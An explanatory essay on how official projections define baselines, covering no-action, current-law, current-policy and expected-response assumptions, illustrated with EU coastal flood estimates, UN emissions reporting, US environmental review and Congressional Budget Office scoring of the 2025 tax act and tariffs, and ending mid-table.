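# No-action, current-policy and expected-response baselines in official projections and AI risk warnings

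## Conditional forecasts and the response they assume

In official projections, a baseline is the projected course of events that a public body uses as its outlook or as the standard against which it measures a change. When the subject is a danger, every baseline contains an assumption, stated or not, about what people will do about it. This assumption can greatly change the projection. In *Adapting to rising coastal flood risk in the EU under climate change*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vousdoukas, Mentaschi and colleagues (2020) estimated current coastal flood damage in the EU and the UK at €1.4 billion a year. For 2100, with high greenhouse gas emissions, they projected damage of either €239 billion or €23 billion a year, depending on the response they assumed.

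Vousdoukas and colleagues get €239 billion by assuming that coastal defences stay at their present height while the sea rises. They get €23 billion by assuming that governments raise dykes wherever the avoided damage repays the cost, which averages €1.9 billion a year. Moderate cuts in emissions roughly halve the damage in 2100, to €111 billion without higher dykes and €12 billion with them, whereas raising the dykes reduces it by a factor of about ten.

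Both figures follow correctly from their assumptions, but neither is a good guess at what will happen. Rich coastal cities are unlikely to go eighty years without responding to rising water, and governments are unlikely to build every dyke that a cost-benefit calculation recommends. A newspaper could honestly print either figure, but the choice would greatly affect how worried its readers were. Warnings about artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty, because the meaning of a given chance of catastrophe depends on whether the person giving it supposes that governments and firms do nothing or has already allowed for what they will probably do.

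### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not anyone thinks them likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has long distinguished the two. Its 2022 *Annex I Glossary* distinguishes projections from predictions on the grounds that projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, treats a projection as a forecast once somebody labels it "most likely". The same number can therefore be either, depending on whether the person publishing it vouches for the assumptions as well as the calculation.

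Not everyone accepts that this difference is real. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) says its population projections are not forecasts. In *Understanding our future population*, Robards (2024), who headed that work, explained that the projections carry present and past trends forward and do not try to predict the effects of future political or economic developments. The office had just raised its long-term assumption for net migration from 245,000 people a year to 315,000. If a later government cuts migration and the population grows more slowly, the office can reply that it never predicted otherwise. ONS (2025) repeated the disclaimer with new projections that assumed still more migration and fewer births.

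The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, calls this "a distinction without difference". It is partly right, because the population projection is part forecast and part supposition. The office consulted experts on where migration was heading before it settled on 315,000, as a forecaster would, and Robards offers the results to people who must decide how many school places and hospitals the country will need. But the office left out future changes of policy, so a reader who wants to know what will happen has to allow for them.

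A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future might go, and it often supplies the assumptions for a projection. Some scenarios start from a set of policies and explore where they lead. A target-driven scenario starts from a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and works backwards to what would be needed to reach it. The International Energy Agency publishes both kinds, and its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that none of the scenarios is a forecast.

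### The two jobs of a baseline

A baseline can be used to describe the outlook or to measure the effect of a proposed change. Some bodies' projections serve both purposes. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) bases its baseline on the assumption that current law generally stays in place, and Congress uses it both to see where the budget is heading and as a benchmark for proposed bills. Other bodies define a baseline only as a reference for measuring the effect of a change. Guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2017), describes a baseline as the "best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action".

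When people can act to reduce a danger, forecasting the damage and evaluating a response require different baselines. A finance ministry budgeting for flood damage should count the dykes that people will probably build. If the same ministry is deciding whether to pay for those dykes, it has to compare damage on a coast with them to damage on a coast without them. The difference, €216 billion a year by 2100 under high emissions, is the gain from building. If its analysts had already included the dykes in the baseline, the difference would disappear and the programme would look worthless, only because everyone expected it to go ahead. The opposite mistake is to use the €239 billion in damage without the dykes as the forecast, since it includes losses that people will probably prevent.

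Official bodies mostly choose among four assumptions about the response. A no-action baseline leaves out a specified set of responses, such as any further raising of dykes. A second kind of baseline assumes that present measures continue, either as the law is written (a current-law baseline) or as governments now act in practice (a current-policy baseline). A stated-policy baseline adds measures that governments have announced or tabled but not yet enacted. An expected-response baseline weights each possible response by how likely it is.

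Readers cannot tell from the word "baseline" alone which of these an author means. Under the IPCC's 2022 definitions, a baseline scenario may assume no climate policies, the policies in place or planned at the time of the research, or little or no adaptation. IPCC (2014) used the term for scenarios that include enacted and planned policies, but still called them "counterfactual constructions" rather than predictions.

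### Adding up the responses

A forecast of danger can change the outcome, because people read it and act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that sometimes no forecast can be correct, meaning that none matches the probabilities that hold after it is published. In the paper's stylised Covid example, the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing the outbreak always comes. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because no outbreak follows, and any forecast of 50% or below is wrong because an outbreak is then certain.

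A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving one number for each response. In the Covid example, it would give the chance of a large outbreak as 100% without distancing and zero with it, and both numbers would remain valid whatever the authorities decided. Boeken and colleagues give the IPCC's temperature projections, one for each path of emissions, as a practical example.

Outside such stylised examples people respond less mechanically, and an overall forecast usually does exist. It can be built from the conditional ones. The overall risk is the sum, over every possible response, of the chance of that response times the risk under it:

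P(catastrophe) = Σ P(response) × P(catastrophe | response)

The upright bar means "given", and the sum runs over all responses, including "no response". An expected-response baseline is the whole sum. The other kinds of baseline each fix one response and give the risk under it.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that some danger is real with probability 50%. If it is real, people respond with probability 90%. If it is not real, they respond anyway with probability 10%, because false alarms happen. Catastrophe can occur only if the danger is real, and then its probability is 80% without a response and 10% with one. In 1,000 such cases, the average result would be this:

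| | Cases | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger real, people respond | 450 | 45 |
| Danger real, no response | 50 | 40 |
| Danger not real, people respond | 50 | 0 |
| Danger not real, no response | 450 | 0 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 85 |

Catastrophe occurs in 45 of the 500 cases where people respond (9%) and in 40 of the 500 where they do not (8%). The overall risk is therefore 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. The formula gives the same answer, since half of 9% plus half of 8% is 8.5%.

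### Two readings of "if nobody acts"

Suppose a minister asks how large the risk is if nobody acts. One way to answer is to take all 1,000 cases and assume that nobody acts in any of them. The danger is real in 500, and 80% of those would then end in catastrophe, so the risk is 400 in 1,000, or 40%. Another way is to look only at the cases in which nobody in fact acted. That gives the 8% already worked out, a fifth of the first answer.

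The 8% is so low because 450 of the 500 cases without a response contained no danger. An observer who learns that nobody responded should therefore lower the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 10%.

Statisticians call this the difference between conditioning and intervening. In *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain that when we condition on a variable having some value, we "narrow our focus" to the cases where it already does, which changes nothing in the world. Intervening sets the variable's value, so its usual causes no longer affect it. In their example, low ice cream sales go together with low crime because cold weather reduces both, but closing every ice cream shop would end sales without changing the crime rate.

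In the invented example, whether the danger is real corresponds to the weather, since it affects both the response and the catastrophe. The formula that Pearl and colleagues call the adjustment formula shows why the two answers differ. It takes the risk without a response, which is 80% for a real danger and zero for an unreal one, and weights each figure by how common that kind of danger is among all cases. Half of all dangers are real, so the result is 40%. The observed figure weights the same two risks by how common each kind of danger is among the cases without a response. Only one in ten of those dangers is real, so the result is 8%.

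Confusing the observed risks with the supposed ones can lead to at least two errors. The first is misjudging whether a response helps. The risk would be 5% if people always responded and 40% if they never did, but the observed risk is 9% with a response and 8% without, so a careless reader might conclude that responding is useless or even slightly harmful. The second error is putting the supposed risks into the formula for the overall risk, which requires the observed ones. Half of 40% plus half of 5% is 22.5%, more than two and a half times the right answer. The supposed risks can replace the observed ones only when people are equally likely to respond whether or not the danger is real.

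Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs, have the same problem. Suppose a contract pays out if there is a catastrophe, but all trades are refunded if there is a response. Well-informed traders would price it at 8%, because they can ignore the cases where they get a refund. The blogger dynomight makes the general point in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, joking that a market would surely rate the blog's readers as more charming than other people, even though reading it makes nobody charming.

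Another weakness of the 8% is that it can shift when somebody publishes a warning. Boeken and colleagues can guarantee that a conditional forecast stays correct if it affects the outcome only through the response and nothing outside the forecast drives both the response and the outcome. The invented example breaks the second condition. If a loud warning makes people respond to half of the unreal dangers instead of a tenth, and changes nothing else, the cases without a response fall from 500 to 300. Those 300 still include the same 40 catastrophes, so the observed risk rises from 8% to about 13%, even though the danger is no worse and the 40% is unchanged.

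*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) observes that "a patient's risk" can mean the risk without treatment or the risk under usual care, and that the developers of many risk calculators do not make clear which they mean. QRISK3, a British calculator, estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its developers used records of people who were not taking statins at the start, but did not account for some of them starting statins later, so it estimates risk under usual care. A doctor who takes this for the untreated risk will underestimate that risk and may not prescribe a drug that would help.

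Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the untreated risk can guide the decision to treat, and that it is also the hardest to estimate. Researchers can't estimate it just by looking at patients who never received the drug, because those patients' doctors may well have seen little need for it. They need records of everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's prospects. No such records exist for a danger that has never occurred, so a figure like the 40% has to come from a model of how the danger works.

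## What "no action" can mean

Vousdoukas and colleagues estimated coastal flood damage of €239 billion a year, assuming that nobody raises Europe's dykes. "No action" here means maintaining the dykes without raising them. Earth banks sink and sea walls crack, so keeping the dykes at their present height until 2100 would take eighty years of repairs. On the same coast, "no action" could mean at least four different assumptions.

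"No action" could mean that every existing measure disappears. All the bodies that run sea defences would stop work, either from today or from some past year, as though they had never begun. Everything else would continue, so the sea would keep rising and people would keep building houses beside it.

In a milder version, governments add nothing new after a cut-off date, such as the day analysts close their list of policies. Existing dykes and laws remain in place. If a law already orders higher dykes in 2035, the analysts have to say whether it counts as existing or new.

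"No action" can also mean that one named actor does not take one proposed step. For example, a port authority might decide not to build a storm barrier. Everyone else continues to act after that decision, and some take measures that the barrier would have made unnecessary, such as raising their own sea walls.

"No action" can also mean that nobody changes their behaviour. Governments, firms and households keep the habits they had on the starting date, even during a flood. Existing defences still work while the hazard grows. An "unmitigated" epidemic projection is based on this assumption, with people meeting as usual while a disease spreads.

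### The UN's "with" and "without" measures

Countries that report their greenhouse gas emissions under the Paris Agreement have to be more exact than this. The rules are in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), which is the annex to decision 18/CMA.1 of the UN climate convention. Paragraphs 92 to 102 deal with projections, and a footnote to paragraph 94 defines three kinds:

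- A "with measures" projection counts the policies that a government has implemented or adopted.
- A "with additional measures" projection also counts the policies it is planning.
- A "without measures" projection leaves out every policy that the government implemented, adopted or planned after a starting year, which the country chooses.

Most countries must publish a "with measures" projection, which assumes their present policies operate, but none has to publish what would happen without those policies. Paragraph 94 uses "shall" for the "with measures" projection and "may" for the other two. Paragraph 92 encourages but does not require projections from developing countries that lack the capacity to meet the full rules. Under paragraph 95, the projection must run at least 15 years past the next year ending in zero or five, so one that a country prepares in 2026 must normally reach 2045.

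Despite its name, a "without measures" projection removes only the policies that came after its starting year. Suppose a country has taxed fuel since 2005, closed its coal plants under a 2020 law, and announced a plan in 2026 to subsidise heat pumps. With none of these policies, it would emit 100 million tonnes in 2045. The tax cuts that by 20 million tonnes, the coal law by 25 million and the subsidies by 10 million.

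| Projection | Policies counted | Emissions in 2045 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Without measures, starting year 2000 | None of the three | 100 |
| Without measures, starting year 2010 | Fuel tax | 80 |
| Without measures, starting year 2025 | Fuel tax, coal law | 55 |
| With measures | Fuel tax, coal law | 55 |
| With additional measures | All three | 45 |

Depending on the starting year it chooses, the country could report that its existing policies save 45 million tonnes, 25 million or none, and still follow the definitions. The saving is zero with a starting year of 2025 because the "without measures" and "with measures" projections are then the same. A government that wants credit for its record would pick an early year. Under paragraph 96, countries are asked to describe their key assumptions, and the starting year is the assumption that readers of a "without measures" figure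 most need to know.

Even the compulsory projection is not quite a forecast, because governments sometimes drop policies they have adopted. Paragraph 87 of the UNFCCC rules calls for each country to identify any measures that have ended since its last report and to explain why. Paragraph 93 forbids using a projection to judge a country's progress towards its Paris pledge unless the country has named that projection as its baseline.

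### The no-action alternative in US environmental review

US environmental review usually concerns one decision by one agency, whereas the UN definitions cover a whole government's policies. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. For decades, regulations under the Act required agencies to include "the alternative of no action" among the options they compared, but did not define it.

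The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) gives two meanings of "no action" in its answer to question 3. If an agency is updating something already under way, such as a plan for managing public land, "no action" means "no change" in the current management or its intensity. If the agency is deciding on a new project, "no action" means that the project does not go ahead.

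The Council also considered the literal reading of "no action" for public land, in which all management stops, and called it a "useless academic exercise". That criticism is fair when an agency is choosing between two management plans, since nobody has proposed abandoning the land. But an agency that wanted to know how much its current management achieves would need to compare it with no management, just as a country needs a "without measures" projection to show how much its climate policies have reduced emissions.

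Under either reading, "no action" applies only to the agency, and other people may still do a great deal. The Council on Environmental Quality gave the example of an agency refusing permission for a railway to a facility. If the refusal would lead to a new road and more trucks, the agency has to count their effects as part of "no action". The no-action alternative can therefore be worse for the environment than the project.

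The no-action alternative does not have to be possible either. The Council wanted agencies to analyse it even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act, because it gave decision-makers a benchmark for measuring the effects of the other options. In those cases it is useful as a baseline for evaluating a response but would make no sense as a forecast.

None of this guidance is now in force. The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its regulations through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule on 8 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The Council's *Archived Guidance & Memos* page lists the *Forty Questions* as withdrawn. The Council probably withdrew it on 29 June 2026, when it withdrew a batch of documents that the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance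 Documents* (2026) does not name.

Congress wrote a "no action alternative" into the Act itself in 2023, so the term remains in law even though the guidance that gave agencies a common explanation of it is gone. According to the law firm Pillsbury, agencies now work mainly from their own procedures, and the template in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Implementation Guidance* is not binding. Two agencies could therefore define "no action" differently, so a reader has to check the definition in each case.

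### What changes anyway

The trucks in the Council's example are a response to the agency's decision, but many other things change regardless of it. A baseline that leaves out one measure should still include those changes. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a handbook for officials who assess proposed EU laws, tells them to compare a policy's effect with the baseline at the same future date, not with the situation today. That baseline should include all relevant national, EU and global policies that officials expect to be in force by the time the new one takes effect, as well as expected trends in population, the economy and technology.

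The toolbox uses car mileage as its example. Rising incomes and smaller households may put more cars on the road, while higher fuel prices may reduce driving. Fuel taxes and spending on transport infrastructure also affect mileage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these trends would raise mileage from 100 today to 120 by 2035, but a new policy holds it to 105. The policy has cut mileage by 15 relative to the 2035 baseline, although a comparison with today would suggest that it had raised mileage by 5.

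Laws that expire are harder to handle, because here "no action" and "no change" are opposites. If a law contains a sunset clause, meaning a date on which it lapses, then the legislature ends the law by doing nothing and has to act to keep things as they are. (The US Congress faces this every year: if it literally did nothing, it would not even pass the bills that fund much of the government.)

The European Commission lets officials choose between two baselines for a law that is due to expire. They can assume that it lapses if a comprehensive evaluation has found it ineffective, though they should avoid this where there is a clear political commitment to continue it in some form. If an evaluation has found it effective, they can instead assume that it continues past its end date, but they should then usually add an option of explicit repeal to show what would be lost without EU action. The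 choice of baseline therefore depends partly on a forecast of what politicians will do.

Assuming that nobody will change their behaviour makes for a poor no-action baseline. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, has graded US agencies' regulatory analyses since 2008. One of its criteria is whether the agency has described the likely state of the world, now and in the future, without federal intervention. Mercatus points out that if consumers and firms respond to news of a previously unknown problem, the problem may not need regulation. The point about baselines holds even if one doesn't share that scepticism about regulation, because an analyst who assumes behaviour won't change will credit the regulation with improvements that people would have made anyway.

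### A dam, new or old

*Defining the no-action alternative for National Environmental Policy Act analyses*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that the meaning of "no action" seems clear for a newly proposed action but ambiguous for a continuing one. A dam is a good test case because it can be either newly proposed or already operating.

If a government proposes a new dam, "no action" means that nobody builds it and the river keeps flooding the valley. Nobody is likely to misunderstand the phrase, though the analyst still has to ask what people will do instead. The town might build flood walls, and the power company might burn more gas.

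Now suppose that the dam has stood above the town for eighty years, and that its owner proposes to rebuild the spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past the dam. A councillor asks how likely the dam is to fail in the next fifty years if there is "no action". In this invented case, the yearly chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 if the owner skips the rebuilding but keeps up the usual maintenance, and 1 in 100 if the owner stops maintenance altogether. If the yearly chance is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives these answers:

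| What "no action" means | What continues | Chance of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| The owner does not rebuild the spillway | Usual maintenance | 4.9% |
| The owner stops all maintenance | Inspection; after ten years the regulator has the reservoir emptied | 9.6% |
| The owner stops all maintenance and nobody else responds | The reservoir stays full | 39.5% |
| The owner takes the dam down | The river floods as it did before the dam | 0% |

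The largest of the non-zero answers is eight times the smallest, and the councillor's question does not determine which is right. Most people would probably want the 4.9%, because the spillway is what is being proposed. The 39.5% figure assumes that the owner dismisses the maintenance crew, which is itself an action, and lets the gates rust while regulators and townspeople watch for half a century without responding. The owner behaves the same way in the 9.6% and 39.5% cases, and the difference comes entirely from what the regulator does.

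Removing every measure does not always produce the most alarming number. Removing a dam reduces its risk of failure to zero, but the town floods as it did before the dam was built. Whether removal is the worst case depends on whether the analyst counts dam failures or flooded houses.

The meaning of "no action" also depends on when the inaction starts. A dam whose owner stopped maintenance twenty years ago is in worse condition than one whose owner stops today, so "no maintenance" carries a different risk in each case.

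The phrase "no action" is therefore incomplete unless its author says who does not act, from what date, and which actions the projection leaves out. For the dam, the author could write, "From 2027 the owner does not rebuild the spillway but maintains the dam as now, and everyone else responds as they normally would."

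## Current law: how the US Congressional Budget Office projects the budget

By statute, the Congressional Budget Office projects the US budget as if Congress will pass no new laws after a cutoff date. Congress has ordered the office to make some exceptions to this rule.

The danger in this case is federal debt. In its February outlook, CBO (2026) projected that debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP to 120% in 2036, exceeding the record of 106% set in 1946.

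### Why the rules are in statute

The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 established the House and Senate budget committees, created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to help them, and required CBO to report every year on spending, revenue, deficits and debt. Most of the detailed rules for the baseline are in section 257 of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985. That section, as printed in Budget Counsel's *Budget Process Law Annotated* (1993), defines a baseline as a projection "based on laws enacted through the applicable date". The Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, points out that CBO makes its own economic forecast but has little freedom over the rest of the baseline.

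Congress needs fixed rules for the baseline because it uses the baseline to enforce its budget rules. Members can object to a bill for breaking a budget rule, and a 2010 law calls for automatic spending cuts if a session's legislation adds to deficits. Both procedures require an estimate of each bill's cost. For tax bills and for programmes that run without yearly funding votes, that estimate is how much the bill would change the deficit from the baseline. Without fixed rules, someone could change a bill's estimated cost by choosing a different baseline.

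The office's deputy director, Hadley (2018), in *The Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*, told Congress that the baseline was a "neutral benchmark" and not a prediction. If the office did predict legislation, a tax cut that everyone expected to pass would appear to cost nothing, like dykes already counted in a flood baseline. The office would also be telling members of Congress how they were about to vote, and they could prove it wrong the same afternoon. (When the office checks how accurate its old projections were, it first allows for the laws passed since.)

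The office does predict how everybody else will behave. For example, it estimates how many people will sign up for a new programme and how government departments will use the discretion that a law gives them. It also allows for the possibility that a proposed regulation will never take effect. According to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), the baseline typically includes 50% of the budgetary effect of a regulation that the administration has formally proposed, and all of it once the regulation is final. It includes none of the effect of a change that officials have only discussed. If a regulation would save $40 billion, the baseline typically shows no saving while the regulation is under discussion, $20 billion once it is proposed and $40 billion once it is final.

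That flat 50% is a crude expected-response baseline for the executive branch. The office gives no weight to new legislation, even when Congress's next move is easy to guess. In August 2025, for example, CBO (2025) told four senior Democrats that a tax act passed the month before would require automatic cuts of $415 billion in 2026 unless Congress passed another law to stop them. Even without such a law, the cuts could not have reached that size, because the rules limited the cut in Medicare, the health programme for older people, to about $45 billion, and only about $120 billion was available from everything else.

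Congress had softened or canceled such cuts before, and it did so again in November 2025. The *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), records that Congress set the running tally of costs to zero, as it had at the end of the previous session. In response to a question from a member of the House, CBO said that its baseline does not assume Congress will keep preventing these cuts.

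### The exceptions to current law

Congress did not want the office's projections to follow current law exactly. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, describes four main exceptions in *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*.

The best-known exception to current law concerns Social Security, the public pension system. By law, its retirement benefits must come from a trust fund, which the office expects to run out of money in the early 2030s. After that, the system could pay out only what it collects, and benefits would fall by roughly a quarter. The baseline includes full benefits anyway. It also includes most programmes that cost more than $50 million a year, and certain taxes that go into trust funds, after they are due to expire.

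A third exception covers "discretionary" spending, which includes most of the defence budget and the running costs of government departments. Congress generally approves this money one year at a time, so strictly, current law provides none after the current year. The baseline assumes that Congress will keep providing it and raise it with inflation. Finally, the baseline ignores the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing.

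In its January 2026 answers, the office put figures on most of these exceptions, using its January 2025 baseline and leaving out interest:

| Under strict current law | In the baseline | Effect on deficits, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and road spending fall to what their trust funds can pay | Full payment | +$1.7 trillion |
| Food stamps and other programmes expire | Most large ones continue | +$1.8 trillion |
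| Taxes on fuel and air travel expire | They continue | −$0.4 trillion |
| Annual funding stops | It continues and grows with inflation | + tens of trillions |
| Borrowing stops at the debt ceiling | It continues | No figure given |

Food stamps account for $1.1 trillion of the second row. The first three rows total $3.1 trillion, which is small compared with the effect of annual funding.

Without these exceptions, the office's estimates for some bills would be absurd. CRFB gives the example of a bill to tighten the limits on future annual funding, which would appear to save nothing if the baseline contained no such funding. Likewise, a bill to raise pensions after the trust fund had run out of money would appear to cost nothing, because the fund could not pay the increase.

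The exceptions have drawbacks too, as Hadley acknowledges in his testimony. Because the baseline already includes the renewal of a large programme, renewing it looks free. A new programme that Congress does intend to end after three years can look more expensive than it is. Assuming that pensions will be paid in full also hides the pension system's financial trouble, although it gives a better idea of what the country would have to borrow to keep its promises. According to CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the office calculates that limiting Social Security to its own revenue would reduce the 2036 debt by 8.1% of GDP, from 120% to about 112%.

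Some conservatives object that the exceptions favour higher spending, as The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, has reported. The table supports their objection, since only the tax exception lowers the projected deficit. But Hadley also notes that Congress often does renew expiring programmes, so the rule makes the baseline more accurate. In effect, Congress has written a few forecasts of its own behaviour into law. These apply to every bill, so nobody can adjust them to suit a particular one.

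### If Congress literally did nothing

In 2015 CRFB calculated how the office's debt projection would change if it dropped these exceptions. Starting from the usual rules, CRFB removed the exceptions for trust funds, expiring programmes and annual funding in turn. It also tested the usual rules with the debt ceiling never raised.

| Assumption | Debt in 2030 (% of GDP) | Debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
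|---|---|---|
| The office's usual rules | 85 | 95 |
| Trust funds pay out only what they can | 81 | 79 |
| Expiring programmes and trust-fund taxes also lapse | 74 | 70 |
| Congress also votes no new annual funding | Paid off by the late 2020s | 0 |
| Usual rules, but Congress never raises the debt ceiling | 35 | 30 |

Under the usual rules, the debt would have reached about 95% of GDP by 2035. If Congress had done nothing at all, the government would have paid it off several years before then. Most of the difference comes from funding that Congress provides each year, which the baseline included at a total of $12.2 trillion over ten years. Without that funding, the government would have spent far less but still collected most taxes, which continue until Congress changes them.

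Projections for Europe's coasts were most alarming when they assumed no action, because the sea rises whether or not anyone responds. Federal debt, by contrast, grows largely because Congress keeps acting. A no-action baseline exaggerates a danger that people's actions limit, but understates one that their actions create. Analysts therefore need to know which kind of danger they are projecting before they treat "no action" as the worst case.

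Paying off the debt this way would leave soldiers unpaid and close government departments. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) estimated at the time that pensions would fall by a quarter in 2032. Its figures leave out the economic damage, which it expected to be substantial in some cases. CRFB did not call any of these outcomes likely. Congress did let much of the annual funding lapse in the autumn of 2025, but restored it in November.

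### Two scores for one tax act

Expiring tax cuts have caused the biggest fight over the baseline. In 2017 a Republican Congress cut income taxes for individuals until the end of 2025. The office's rules extend large spending programmes past their expiry dates, but they do not extend most tax cuts, so the current-law baseline showed taxes going up in 2026. A current-policy baseline would have shown the lower taxes continuing. (The International Energy Agency's Current Policies Scenario uses similar words for something different.)

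President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. It made the expiring tax cuts permanent and expanded them, increased spending on defence and border security, and cut food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In its final estimate, CBO (2025) found that the act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034 compared with current law, because revenue would fall by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reports that CBO also found the act would reduce deficits by $366 billion compared with a current-policy baseline.

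An earlier pair of figures, from June 2025, applies to the Senate's version of the bill:

| | Senate version, June 2025 | Act as signed, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with current law | Deficits rise by $3.3 trillion | Deficits rise by $3.4 trillion |
| Compared with current policy | Deficits fall by $507.6 billion | Deficits fall by $366 billion |

The baselines differ by about $3.8 trillion in both columns. This is the cost of keeping the 2017 tax cuts, which counts as part of the bill under current law but not under current policy. Having two baselines confused even specialist reporters. *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune, gave the $507.6 billion as a cost. Bloomberg Government's version, *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), correctly gave it as a saving, matching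 the minus sign in CBO's published estimate (2025).

The choice of baseline also affected whether the bill complied with the Senate's rules. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, had adjusted the Senate's baseline so that it extended 26 provisions of the 2017 act. The budget plan for the year let the Senate Finance Committee add $1.5 trillion to deficits. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a CBO letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, reported that the committee's part of the bill would add nearly $3.5 trillion compared with current law but would save $0.3 trillion compared with the Senate's baseline. It therefore exceeded the limit only when measured against current law. The same was true of the Byrd Rule, which bars bills of this kind from raising deficits after the first ten years. The committee's part of the bill would break that rule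 only if measured against current law.

### The case for each baseline

Supporters of the current-policy baseline say that someone who pays the same tax rate in 2026 as in 2025 has not had a tax cut, so it is odd to say that the government has spent trillions of dollars on one. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, argued that CBO was the one using a "gimmick" when it counted extending existing tax breaks as a cost, according to OPB's *Trump tax bill will add $2.4 trillion to the deficit* (2025). OMB, which Vought runs, later wrote that the baseline required by law "does not properly represent the current policy outlook".

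OMB estimated that the act would actually save $1.4 trillion, almost four times CBO's estimate of $366 billion. OMB counted one more year, but that explains only $244 billion of the difference. People who agree on current policy can therefore still disagree widely about a bill's cost.

House Budget Committee Democrats reply in their *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* (2025) that Republicans chose the expiry dates in 2017 because permanent tax cuts would have broken the Byrd Rule. They add that section 257 requires a current-law baseline, and that Congress had never before officially told its scorekeepers to measure tax cuts against current policy. When Congress extended President George W. Bush's expiring tax cuts, the official cost estimate used current law and came to $4 trillion over ten years. The Democrats also cite a letter from budget experts across the political spectrum, who warned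 that budget rules become pointless once Congress can choose its own score.

The opponents' best argument is that switching baselines between bills can leave part of a policy's cost uncounted. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year, and Congress passes it for five years and then extends it for another five. Under current law, each bill scores as $500 billion, and the total is the true cost of $1 trillion. If Congress uses current law for the first bill and current policy for the extension, the extension scores as zero, and half of the cost never appears in any estimate.

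This also answers part of the complaint that the office treats spending more generously than taxes. Under the $50 million rule, the cost of a programme's later years can count when Congress first creates it, even if the programme has an expiry date. Renewal can then score as free because that cost has already been counted. Congress could treat tax cuts the same way, but it would have to count their full cost at the start, which it did not do in 2017.

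Current policy was the better forecast in 2025, because Congress kept the tax cuts. Measuring what the act changed is harder, because it depends on what would have happened if the act had failed. Taxes would have gone up under the law as written, but Congress might well have passed another extension before many people noticed. Someone who thought that likely could reasonably say that the act added less than $3.4 trillion to deficits. But the Senate's rules require one figure per bill, and a figure that depended on a guess about other bills would be easy to manipulate.

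The same dispute will probably recur, because the 2025 act also has temporary provisions, including a tax break on tips. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, reports that the Congressional Budget Office puts the act's cost with interest at $4.1 trillion, or $5 trillion if Congress makes those provisions permanent. CRFB's *Final OBBBA Score Confirms Long Road to Fiscal Recovery* gives $5.5 trillion for the permanent version.

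### Tariffs and the 2026 outlook

Laws can also change without a vote in Congress. The February 2026 outlook was based on trade policy as of 20 November 2025, when high tariffs were in force. The office calculated that the rise in tariffs would reduce deficits by $3 trillion over 2026–2035, counting interest and economic effects. On 20 February 2026, days after the outlook came out, the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could not impose many of those tariffs under the emergency law he had used.

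In early March the office estimated that the ruling would add $2 trillion to deficits between 2026 and 2036. Of that, $1.6 trillion was lost revenue and other direct effects, and $400 billion was extra interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *CBO highlights the good news in Trump’s lost tariff revenue*). The estimate left out refunds to importers, who had paid about $150 billion under the emergency law (Power 107, *Trump’s newest tariff program won’t raise nearly as much money*).

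The administration quickly brought in other tariffs. In late April the office's director, Phillip Swagel, said these might raise $800 billion to $900 billion, which would leave deficits about $1.1 trillion higher than in the February outlook. He also said the office was not yet comfortable making a long-term estimate, according to The Fiscal Times' *Tariff Changes Could Raise Deficits by $1.1 Trillion Over 10 Years* (2026).

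The office had already revised its tariff figures several times. It first estimated in June 2025 that the new tariffs would cut deficits by $2.8 trillion. CBS News reported that this estimate assumed the tariffs would be permanent. By August 2025 the estimate had grown to $4 trillion, according to Axios' *Tariffs will lower deficits by $4 trillion over a decade, CBO says* (2025).

| Date | What the office was estimating | Effect on deficits over about ten years |
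|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New tariffs | −$2.8 trillion |
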